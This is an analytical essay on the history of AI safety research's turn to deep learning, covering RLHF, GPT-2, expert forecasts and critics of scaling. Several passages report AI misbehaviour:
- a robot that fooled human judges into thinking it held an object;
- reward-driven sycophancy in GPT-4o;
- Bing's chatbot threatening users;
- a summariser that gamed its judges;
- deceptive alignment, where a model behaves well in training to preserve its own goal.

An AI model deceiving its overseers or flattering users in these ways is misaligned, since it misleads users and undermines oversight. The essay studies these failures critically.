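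These arguments do not mention deep learning, but they are relevant to it because the sooner AI came, the more likely it was to use existing methods. They also show that people close to MIRI were arguing for a mixed portfolio by 2015, so the reasoning was available before Christiano's argument and AlphaGo.

### How far the objections go

MIRI was a small institute, and small institutes often do best by specialising. The model's best split of researchers is for the whole field. If nine of the field's 30 researchers should work on deep learning, an institute of ten mathematicians can do none of it as long as nine of the other 20 do. But in 2014 hardly anyone else in the field was working on deep learning, so this is a better defence of MIRI's researchers than of the funders who could have paid someone to do it.

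Ord's worry that others would do the work anyway applies most to faults that annoy customers, such as mislabelled pictures. A company has less reason to correct a program that makes money by manipulating people, as in Christiano's example. Early research is also worth less the more others will do later. If returns are logarithmic, one more year of research is worth a tenth as much when others will eventually do 100 years of it as when they will do ten. Anyone who expected general AI in 2050 could reasonably leave much of the work to a larger future field, but if it came in 2025, that field might not exist in time.

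Early work might also have failed to transfer to later systems, because the networks of 2012 were very different from the transformers that followed. The model can include this by lowering a. If only half of the value carries over, a field that would otherwise have given deep learning 30 per cent of its effort should give it 18 per cent. If only a tenth carries over, which is roughly Ord's figure, the share falls to 4 per cent, or about one person in 30. With the same transfer at p = 0.1, the share is a third of one person's time. Poor transfer is therefore a good reason to avoid a large programme, but only a weak reason to ignore the subject. Research on learning from human preferences is the best case for checking how much early work did carry over.

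Some safety work on neural networks also makes them more useful, which could bring general AI closer. If this harm outweighed the benefit, a was negative and the right share was zero, however likely deep learning was to succeed. This objection is the hardest to answer with a formula, because the harm depends on the project. Studying how networks fail carries less of this risk than building better ones to study.

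### Waiting until experts agree

If safety researchers had waited until AI experts agreed that current methods would lead to general AI, they would still have been waiting in March 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers who dislike guessing probabilities might prefer this rule because it is simpler and would have avoided false alarms such as Watson.

That month the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research, for which it had surveyed 475 people (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. According to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026), 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce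 general AI.

The 76 per cent figure may rest on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55 per cent took the section on reasoning, and 31 per cent took the one on robots and other embodied AI. The society's members also include many specialists in other methods. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person.

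The question was also narrower than the one a safety researcher has to answer. Someone could think scaling alone insufficient and still expect deep learning, with a few additions, to be the main route. An "unlikely" outcome can also be probable enough to matter. Suppose the 76 per cent gave scaling a 15 per cent chance on average, while the others gave it 60 per cent. The average over everyone would be about 26 per cent. With a equal to b, the model would then assign about a quarter of the field to current methods, which is a substantial programme even though the survey seems to favour waiting.

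The leaders of AI companies disagreed with the academics. Fortune (2025) compared the survey with statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that systems pointing towards general AI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said it could arrive as early as 2026. Both men were raising enormous sums on such expectations, so outsiders had good reason to discount their statements. But Yann LeCun sided with the academics, even though his networks had helped to start the boom and he worked for Meta, another large AI company, so neither expertise nor commercial interest determined what people believed.

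Later events count against relying on the sceptical majority. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Most AI experts had expected slower progress, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, also reports his own misses, including giving such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

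Expert opinion can also shift too abruptly to serve as a signal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that the researchers' date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task had moved 13 years earlier in one year. A field that needs several years to train its people cannot wait for such a signal. O'Donovan's team objects to treating researchers as forecasters at all, because a single probability doesn't show how much they disagree or how uncertain they are. The same criticism applies to the p in the model, so a range is safer than one figure.

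Experts still disagreed in late 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a panel of 12 experts assembled by Stanford University reported on 10 November that scaling was running short of good data and becoming too expensive. The panel expected further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. On the same day, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

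Some people think general AI already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither specified a definition or a test. Without one, experts could keep disagreeing about whether current methods will lead to general AI even after those methods have produced it.

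## Learning from human preferences: what an earlier start could have achieved

Turning to deep learning sooner would have been worthwhile only if safety researchers could have done something useful with the extra years. One fairly concrete test is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a project that taught neural networks to perform tasks by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. The team of six came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg. AI companies later used the same basic method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT and many other chatbots.

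The example favours the critics because people chose it knowing that it had succeeded. MIRI's machine learning programme began a year before the paper appeared and largely stalled. The 2017 project can therefore show what a good project might have gained from an earlier start, but not what a typical project would have gained.

### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a program to raise a score. An Atari game already has a score, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg. A person could score the program's behaviour instead, but these programs practise for far too long for someone to watch it all. In the Atari experiments, each program practised for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second.

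Christiano's team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements and do nearly all the marking. The training repeats four steps:

1. The program practises, at first by acting at random, and the software selects pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds.
2. A person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices made so far.
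4. The program learns to raise the score that the reward model gives it. Its behaviour changes, which supplies new clips to compare.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If these numbers add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give each option a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 per cent. Chess ratings use a similar rule to predict who will win a game. When a person picks the option that the reward model rated less likely, training adjusts the totals in favour of that option. The team also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so the prediction never rises above 95 per cent.

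The team asked people to compare clips because their comparisons were more consistent than their ratings. For each Atari game, a person compared 5,500 pairs of clips. The clips added up to about five hours of play, just over 0.5 per cent of the program's practice.

### What the experiments found

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks, such as walking and swimming | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
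| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most, but often below training on the true score |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

The last three tasks matter most because they had no ready-made score. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the simulated robot practised for about 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a score for backflips by hand, but the resulting movement was less elegant.

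The results on the Atari games were uneven. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because people rewarded the program for getting closer to other cars before it had passed any. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The results with human feedback come from a single run per task, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the three new behaviours and two of the robot tasks.

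Christiano and colleagues estimated low costs for an Atari game, about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing. Before 2017, by Christiano's account, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. The experiments showed that it was practical for simple tasks.

### What people could have built in 2012 and 2014

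Most of the ingredients were older than the turn to deep learning.

| Ingredient | Available from |
|---|---|
| The formula that turns comparisons into scores | 1952 |
| Programs that learn a model of a person's feedback | 2008 |
| Programs that learn from comparisons of behaviour | 2011 |
| The robot simulator | 2012 |
| Software for testing programs on Atari games | 2013 |
| A deep network that learned Atari games | December 2013, with a fuller version in 2015 |
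| The two reinforcement learning algorithms the team used | 2015 and 2016 |

In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone had people train a program to play Tetris by rewarding its moves. The program built a model of the person's rewards and chose the moves with the highest predicted reward. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, learning about ten times as fast as the best programs that learned without a human trainer. The motive was practical, since mistakes during learning do a lot of harm in driving or financial investment, as they point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

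In 2012 two other groups were already working on learning from comparisons. One used small problems and features programmers had chosen by hand, and the other tested its method on simulated answers instead of answers from real people. The 2017 team included a simple pendulum among its robot tasks because earlier work had typically attempted tasks like that. A safety researcher could therefore have joined this research in 2012 without having a view on deep learning, but could not have trained a program to play Atari games from the screen, with or without human feedback.

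A rough version of the 2017 experiment was possible by 2014. The Atari network of December 2013 had already learned the same seven games, but it would have been harder to use with a reward model that keeps changing while the program learns. Christiano and colleagues preferred a family of algorithms that copes well with changing rewards, and the good versions for deep networks came in 2015 and 2016. Experiments were also slower, since an Atari run that took a day in 2017 took about a week with the methods of 2015. A capable specialist who started in early 2014 might have had a working result during 2015.

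The idea does not seem to be much older than that. Christiano first wrote on the topic in 2015. In an undated essay, Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, he proposed training an "evaluator" to predict people's ratings or comparisons, then using the evaluator to train a system that answers questions. He guessed that making this work would be "both challenging and informative". His resources were small. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) records a recommended grant of $50,000 for his research on human oversight while he was a doctoral student.

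Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, and the paper appeared that June. Once he had a laboratory and experienced colleagues, the project took about half a year at most. Much of the delay after 2014 therefore came from a lack of people and money, though better algorithms also made the project quicker. An earlier start could have saved perhaps two years on this step.

### What two years would have been worth

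Christiano set out the benefits in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks researchers can hardly work on difficult alignment problems before they have implemented the basic solutions. Without a working system, they can only argue about how one would fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human judgements. Researchers also learn which plans are workable by building things. Christiano says Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice, although some are not much more complicated than methods people have since built in small steps.

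The 2017 experiments support him on a small scale. In one test, the team replaced people with software that knew the true score, and collected all of its comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of that score. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, so rallies never ended. So people have to keep judging as the program's behaviour changes. Somebody might have guessed this in advance, but a rough experiment in 2015 would have shown it.

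An earlier result could also have improved the safety field's standing with machine learning specialists. In a July 2017 interview, Amodei said that safety research should be valuable as ordinary machine learning, because this ties it to experimental results (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017). He worried that researchers had made great progress on prediction and action but little on giving systems complex goals. In his view, if general AI came soon, by scaling up existing methods, people might have too little experience specifying goals to get them right. He also expected companies to invest too little in such research, since most of its benefits would come later.

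The work did attract people. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, keen to work first on human feedback and then on debate, and in 2018 he began building a larger team to apply human feedback to language models. If the number of specialists doubles every two years, as in the earlier example, starting two years sooner would have produced about twice as many by the time language models became useful.

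The language models available at the time would also have limited what an earlier start could achieve. Christiano considered language models the most important place to study alignment. In mid-2017 he and a colleague tried the method on a pre-transformer language model, but the result did not look promising enough to pursue. He had planned to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018, but the team completed it in 2019. A paper on Atari in 2015 would not have produced better language models. It would have helped this later work mainly by training a team, which might have saved some months.

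Christiano concedes a stronger version of this point. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF worked poorly even with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods suited to small models. He had expected debate and similar techniques to give interesting results with a smaller version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100.

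The basic method, however, carried over from simulated robots to chatbots with little change. Both used comparisons, a reward model fitted by the same formula, and reinforcement learning against that model. Ord's rough estimate that early research might keep a tenth of its value looks too pessimistic for this project, and a higher figure would raise the value of work on current methods in the allocation model. In 2014, a researcher had reason to think that people would always want a way to tell machines what they prefer, but could not have relied on the same technique working on systems trained to predict text.

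### Did it speed up AI development?

RLHF makes AI systems more useful as well as better behaved. A critic replying to Christiano's post argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, which is 2 to 5 per cent of the critic's own estimate of total investment, $200 billion to $500 billion.

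Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, easy access, and the fact that few people had noticed how good the models already were. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations could have had nearly the same effect. The critic doubted this, because a company cannot sell a chatbot that embarrasses it, and RLHF gives finer control over what a chatbot will refuse to say.

The available evidence did not settle the matter. OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate answers that people rated highly, and a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano saw a real but modest improvement in the successor, though the two models might have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, which insulted and threatened users and had reportedly not gone through RLHF. That report was partly guesswork, and another participant blamed the chatbot's behavior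 on poor training data.

Both men estimated the harm. Christiano guessed that OpenAI would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks if it had never released ChatGPT. The critic put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of that, or 4 to 8 weeks, to RLHF. Christiano's "wild" guess was that all his own work on RLHF and language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up powerful AI by a few days. Both were estimating the effect of their own side's choices in a dispute they cared about, and neither could measure it.

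Another objection in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is that safety researchers achieved nothing by developing RLHF if companies would have done it anyway, and made AI more dangerous if not. Christiano answered that the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner, and that harms must be weighed against benefits before calling the total negative. His logic is right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. If having RLHF two years earlier helps safety researchers, it may help companies too.

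With an earlier start, that second effect would probably have been small at first. Nobody could have sold a program that played Atari games in 2015, and a commercial chatbot still required better language models. The danger is that a more experienced team would have turned GPT-3 into something like ChatGPT soon after GPT-3's release in 2020, a year or two early. Christiano thought the more serious criticism was that people concerned about safety had helped to train language models at all.

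Someone deciding in 2014 or 2017 could foresee what kind of harm this research might do, but not how much. Amodei openly wanted safety research to be useful for current problems, and useful research can make AI more profitable. The critic recalls warning for about two years before 2023 that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI products, but those warnings came several years after the decision to start.

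Within months of the 2017 paper, another group, at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin, produced a deep-network version of the method Knox and Stone had developed at the university. Machine Design's *The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning* presents it as a way for operators to teach robots. This suggests that safety researchers sped up the general idea by less than its later fame implies, and so deserve less credit for developing it and less blame for not starting sooner.

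### Limits known in 2017 and limits found later

The method trains a system to do what people approve of, which is not always what they want. OpenAI's 2017 announcement described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

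Amodei also told The Register (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017) that the results were limited to very simple environments. Christiano had believed since 2015 that simple versions might fail, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an action and because a system might behave well until it could do serious damage. Researchers could therefore know that the method was incomplete without the experience of chatbots.

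Experience showed that a common failure of chatbots trained on people's approval is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with their mistakes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training and, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the changes had weakened its main reward signal.

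Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can make models more sycophantic. In the idealised case, reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correcting answer. After training, the model agrees 40 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 65 per cent at β = 2. If the correcting answers score one point higher instead, agreement falls to 8 per cent at β = 1.

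Shapira and colleagues measured how often each case occurs, using factual questions in which the user suggests or presses for a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers increased agreement with the user on these questions and reduced it on the others.

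So the same training makes a model more truthful on most of these questions and less truthful on a large minority. The exact share may not apply to commercial chatbots, because companies use private reward models and the researchers instructed the model to agree or disagree. But the problem comes from people's judgements, and more of the same training would not remove it. The team also suspects, but has not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. This would fit the GPT-4o episode, in which users rated replies to their own messages.

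The team proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. Developers would first need a program that reliably detects such agreement, even when the user only hints at the belief. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

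## 2019: GPT-2 and the doubts that remained

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a network it had trained only to predict the next word in a text. The same network could also answer questions about a passage, summarise an article and translate a little without training for those tasks, though it often did them badly. By contrast, the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol could only play Go, and DeepMind had trained a separate network for each Atari game.

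### How one network did several tasks

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) started from the idea that ordinary text contains examples of many tasks. A news story might quote a remark in French and then give it in English, so a network that predicts the English words has in effect translated the French. The team trained transformers of four sizes on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters.

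To make GPT-2 do a task, the researchers wrote a text that the answer would naturally continue. For a summary, they followed an article with "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces one. For a French translation, they gave it pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, then a new English sentence and another equals sign. They did not change the network between tasks.

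| Task | GPT-2 | Best other system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what a pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| Supply the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 59.2% | over 95% |
| Choose the missing noun in a children's story | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |
| Answer questions about a passage (score out of 100) | 55 | nearly 89 | 89 |
| Answer factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50% | not given |

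A typical pronoun question asks what "it" means in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Such questions interest AI researchers because answering them takes knowledge of trophies and suitcases as well as grammar. The test had only 273 questions, so GPT-2's lead over the previous record was about 19 answers. In the last row, the other systems could look things up in documents, while GPT-2 had to rely on what it had learned in training.

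GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and they got details wrong, such as how many cars had crashed. Its translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Its answer to a question about which state forms the western boundary of Montana was "Montana". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) adds that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and did worse on technical ones. Radford and colleagues thought GPT-2 was still far from usable in practice on tasks it had not been trained for.

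The effect of size mattered more for the future than any single score. From smallest to largest, the four networks scored 46.0, 55.5, 60.1 and 63.2 per cent on the last-word test. The gain from each doubling in size fell from about six points to four and then to three. Even if each further doubling had kept adding three points, a network would have needed about 2 trillion parameters to match people. But all four networks were still improving with more training, and OpenAI expected more data and computing power to help on the other tasks too.

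Someone who had extended the three-point line in 2019 would have predicted a score of about 84 per cent for a network the size of GPT-3. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 76 per cent, or 86 per cent when first shown some examples of the test. The trend therefore predicted performance on this test fairly well. But no one could tell from it whether a network that predicts words well would also learn to plan or do research, which is what the dispute over general AI was about.

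### Sutton's lesson from 70 years of research

A month after the GPT-2 announcement, *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019), gave a general reason to expect progress from scale. Sutton argued that knowledge researchers build into a program helps at first, but the gains level off, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes the program. His argument resembles Gwern's explanation of why deep learning came as a surprise.

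His four examples were chess, Go, vision and speech recognition. Deep Blue's victory dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s, and deep learning later beat those statistical methods.

Most of this history was available well before 2019, so critics can fairly ask why safety researchers did not draw the lesson earlier. But Sutton chose cases in which general methods had won, and did not count those that had failed despite more computing power. He also did not say which general method would win, or when. He named search and learning as two that seemed to scale without limit, and did not mention GPT-2. A reader could agree with him and still expect general AI to come from a learning method that nobody had yet invented. In 2025 Sutton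 doubted that language models were the way forward, partly because they depend on text written by people.

### The case against scaling alone

Sarah Constantin (2017) had argued in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* that if general AI came within about a century, it would need a conceptual breakthrough. Humans can reason from general statements such as "All men are mortal". This requires a concept of "men" that stays the same when the raw data change, for example when a program trained on 64 by 64 pixel images receives 128 by 128 pixel images. Nobody knew how to combine general statements with probabilities in a general way. Since a neural network can be seen as a simplified model of probabilities, she thought researchers did not know how to do this with neural networks either.

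Expecting scaling to be enough therefore meant believing that networks would learn concepts on their own, without their designers understanding how. Constantin thought this was as unlikely as accidentally finding a cure for cancer in a large amount of biological data.

Constantin's argument is weak where it moves from what researchers can design to what training can find. As a LessWrong reader objected, she offered little evidence that networks had not already learned high-level concepts. She acknowledged that neural networks might be an easier special case, and said she would need to learn more about it.

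Her conclusion was also fairly moderate. She thought general AI was very unlikely to arrive without at least some further minor advances, and she counted convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belonged to, as a minor advance. The transformer, which researchers at Google published four months later, was arguably an advance of that size. The success of language models therefore counts against her doubts about networks learning concepts, but not clearly against her prediction.

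In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus listed ten concerns about the method and suggested that it "may well be approaching a wall". He cited experiments to support several of them. A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when testers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the passages in a reading comprehension test, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75 to 36 per cent. Marcus concluded that the networks had learned superficial patterns that worked only in conditions close to their training.

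He also pointed out that anyone told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can say at once whether they have one. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition like this, and usually needed thousands of examples or more. That was a fair description of the networks of early 2018, but in 2020 GPT-3 could use an invented word sensibly after reading its definition.

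In September 2019 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*, which argued that reliable AI needs an explicit understanding of the world as well as statistical patterns. Marcus soon tested GPT-2 with a prompt saying that he had dropped his clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and asking where they were. GPT-2 continued with "at my mom's house". Deep learning researchers reported similar weaknesses in 2019. A team at Facebook, for example, saw growing evidence that language systems were exploiting accidental patterns in test data.

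Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning, shared Marcus's view on this point. According to Marcus's account in Nautilus, Bengio said in an interview that deep learning had to be able to reason, learn about causes and explore the world, and that he wanted to build on it rather than forget it. Marcus agreed with nearly all of this, and wrote in his own critique that deep learning was unlikely to disappear and should not.

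The doubts of 2017 to 2019 were a much better argument against expecting general AI soon than against studying neural networks. These critics doubted that larger networks would be enough, but Marcus and Bengio both expected networks to be part of whatever came next, and a safety researcher choosing what to work on should have noticed that. If general AI turned out to need two or three new ideas in addition to deep learning, research on what networks learn and how they fail would still have been useful.

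In a July 2019 essay on AI timelines, Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's stalled machine learning programme, argued that people who talked about general AI had incentives to make it seem close. Alarm brought attention and money, and the fear that someone else would build it first gave them a reason to keep their plans secret, which protected those plans from criticism. She also thought that reactions to Marcus on Twitter showed that specialists considered public criticism of deep learning rude, even when they agreed with it.

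Readers objected that one could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates. One pointed out that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all said general AI was far off, and that researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding feared hype. Taylor accepted that pressure towards mainstream opinion existed, but thought the pressure she had described was having large effects. A machine learning researcher she had quoted replied that the quotation lacked context, since he was more sceptical than Marcus that general AI would arrive soon. She added a note linking to his reply.

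Her argument is a good reason to discount what people say when they profit from alarm, but it offers almost no evidence about neural networks, whose abilities don't depend on anyone's motives. One participant who had worried about a coming crash in public opinion wrote six years later that the "AI boosters" of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI.

### What machine learning researchers expected

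Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018. Most answered in September and October 2019, seven months after the GPT-2 announcement, and a technical error delayed some answers until March 2020. From 296 usable responses, the team calculated an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. It put the 2016 survey through the same calculation and got 2058. (Grace and colleagues had combined those answers differently, which is why their own figure was about 2061.)

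The definitions differed too. The 2016 definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By 2019 they only had to do over 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than a typical person paid to do them, which sounds easier. If it is, the stable date means that expectations moved slightly later. The team also contacted people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers it could match, the date for an even chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could be random.

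Yet respondents expected some nearer achievements much sooner than before. The year by which they gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change. Specialists could therefore be impressed by the new models without changing their minds about general AI. The team did not ask how likely deep learning was to lead to general AI, and it did not publish until 2022, so nobody could have used the results to plan in 2019.

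### Safety research from 2018 to 2022

By 2019 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were routinely working on neural networks. In 2017 DeepMind had published a set of small test worlds for checking whether a learning program causes side effects or resists being switched off. In September 2019 OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-2 on human preferences. When they used the method to train a network to summarize articles, it learned mostly to copy sentences from them, probably because the human judges could easily check copied sentences for accuracy. This was a milder version of the failure in which a simulated robot hand only appeared to hold an object.

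Theory had also moved closer to deep learning. In June 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, several of them connected with MIRI, published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They observed that training is a search for a network that scores well, and asked what would happen if that network was itself searching for ways to reach a goal. Its goal could differ from getting a high score. For example, if running to the right always earned points during training, a network might learn to aim for the right-hand side instead of the points.

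The paper's most worrying case is a network that understands it is in training. If it has a goal of its own and expects training to change that goal, it has a reason to behave well until training ends. Hubinger's team called this deceptive alignment. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. The argument applies to systems made by training and would have made little sense for a program whose designers had written its goal by hand. Agent foundations researchers could do this sort of work once they took deep learning as their starting point.

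The paper contained no experiments. Two years later, another group tested part of the idea with CoinRun, a simple video game that OpenAI had released in December 2018. During training, a coin always lay at the far end of the level, and the program earned a reward for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained program often ran past it to the end of the level. The technology for this experiment already existed in mid-2019. Hubinger later said that experiments had looked much less promising in those years. He was right about deception, because no network in 2019 could have understood its own situation. But researchers could have tested the simpler case of a network learning the wrong goal, although that experiment is easier to think of now that somebody has done it.

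In November 2018, three months before GPT-2, Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default, partly for fear that the results might speed up AI. One aim of the research was to find new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to the training methods behind deep learning. MIRI was therefore still betting that such an alternative could be ready in time. In December 2020 it reported that the research had largely failed, because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus.

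In 2022 Richard Ngo and two colleagues described the alignment problem for deep learning systems, and remarked that most writing on the problem still engaged little with deep learning. The remark helped justify their own paper, but they knew the literature well. It fits the general arguments about AI risk better than it fits research at AI companies. OpenAI, for example, had used human feedback to train models to summarise text in 2020 and to follow instructions by early 2022. Ten years after AlexNet, some of the field had turned to deep learning, but many of its best-known arguments still took little account of it.

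### How to test "the right bet"

Duncan Sabien described MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 as an ambitious project with many people working on a speculative idea. It produced almost nothing, but he called it "absolutely the right bet". Outcome bias makes people too quick to reject this defence. The push may have been separate from the research announced in 2018, since MIRI had given up on much of that by the end of 2020.

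The failure alone is weak evidence that the project was a bad bet. Suppose that good long shots succeed one time in five and bad ones one time in fifty, and that an outsider thinks a project equally likely to be either. After it fails, the chance that it was a good bet drops only from 50 to 45 per cent. Long shots usually fail even when they are worth taking, so a failed one is weaker evidence against the people who tried it than a patient's death is against a surgeon.

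For the same reason, "it was a long shot" can excuse any failure, so the defence needs evidence other than the result. The best evidence would be a document written before the project that estimated its chance of success and explained what success would achieve. Outsiders would also need to know what resources the project used and what the same people could otherwise have done, because a long shot can justify its resources and still be worse than the alternative. In 2020, those people could have been experimenting on GPT-2 or GPT-3.

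A prospective donor asked MIRI for much of this in 2025, including which failed projects had been justified by what it knew at the time and how it had divided its budget. In reply, Sabien named the push but gave no odds or costs. He said MIRI wanted freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one at length, and that fear of speeding up AI was not why it had published no complete list of projects and spending. Some donors are happy to give on those terms, but outsiders can't tell from his answer whether the bet was right.

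Sabien also said that MIRI's staff estimate a project's chance of working fairly accurately. To check that claim, readers would need MIRI to publish a long list of estimates, because even ten projects with a 10 per cent chance each would have a 35 per cent chance of all failing. MIRI's decision in 2014 to concentrate on agent foundations is easier to judge, because Soares and Fallenstein published their reasons at the time, and readers can assess those reasons without knowing how the research turned out.

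### Was uncertainty still a good reply?

By the end of 2019, deep learning had spread to language, and one network could attempt tasks nobody had trained it for. Larger versions did better on most of them. But there were also many signs of shallow learning, and most experts expected human-level AI to take decades. If the successes since spring 2016 were again twice as likely if deep learning was the main route as if it was not, the 2016 range of 10 to 50 per cent rises to roughly 20 to 65 per cent.

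The factor of two is again a judgement, but the case for working on deep learning no longer depended much on the exact figure. Christiano had argued from a chance of just over 10 per cent, and the bottom of the new range was well above that. To be the better choice, a year of work on deep learning now had to be worth between one and a half and five times as much as a year of agent foundations if deep learning turned out to be the route, assuming the mathematics kept its value either way.

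The work had also become easier to start. OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text, but it released the smallest version immediately, a larger one in May and the full model in November. A researcher with an ordinary graphics card could study how the small version stored facts, or how easily a misleading prompt changed its answers. More ambitious experiments would probably have had disappointing results, since Christiano later found that most attempts to build on human feedback worked poorly even with GPT-3.

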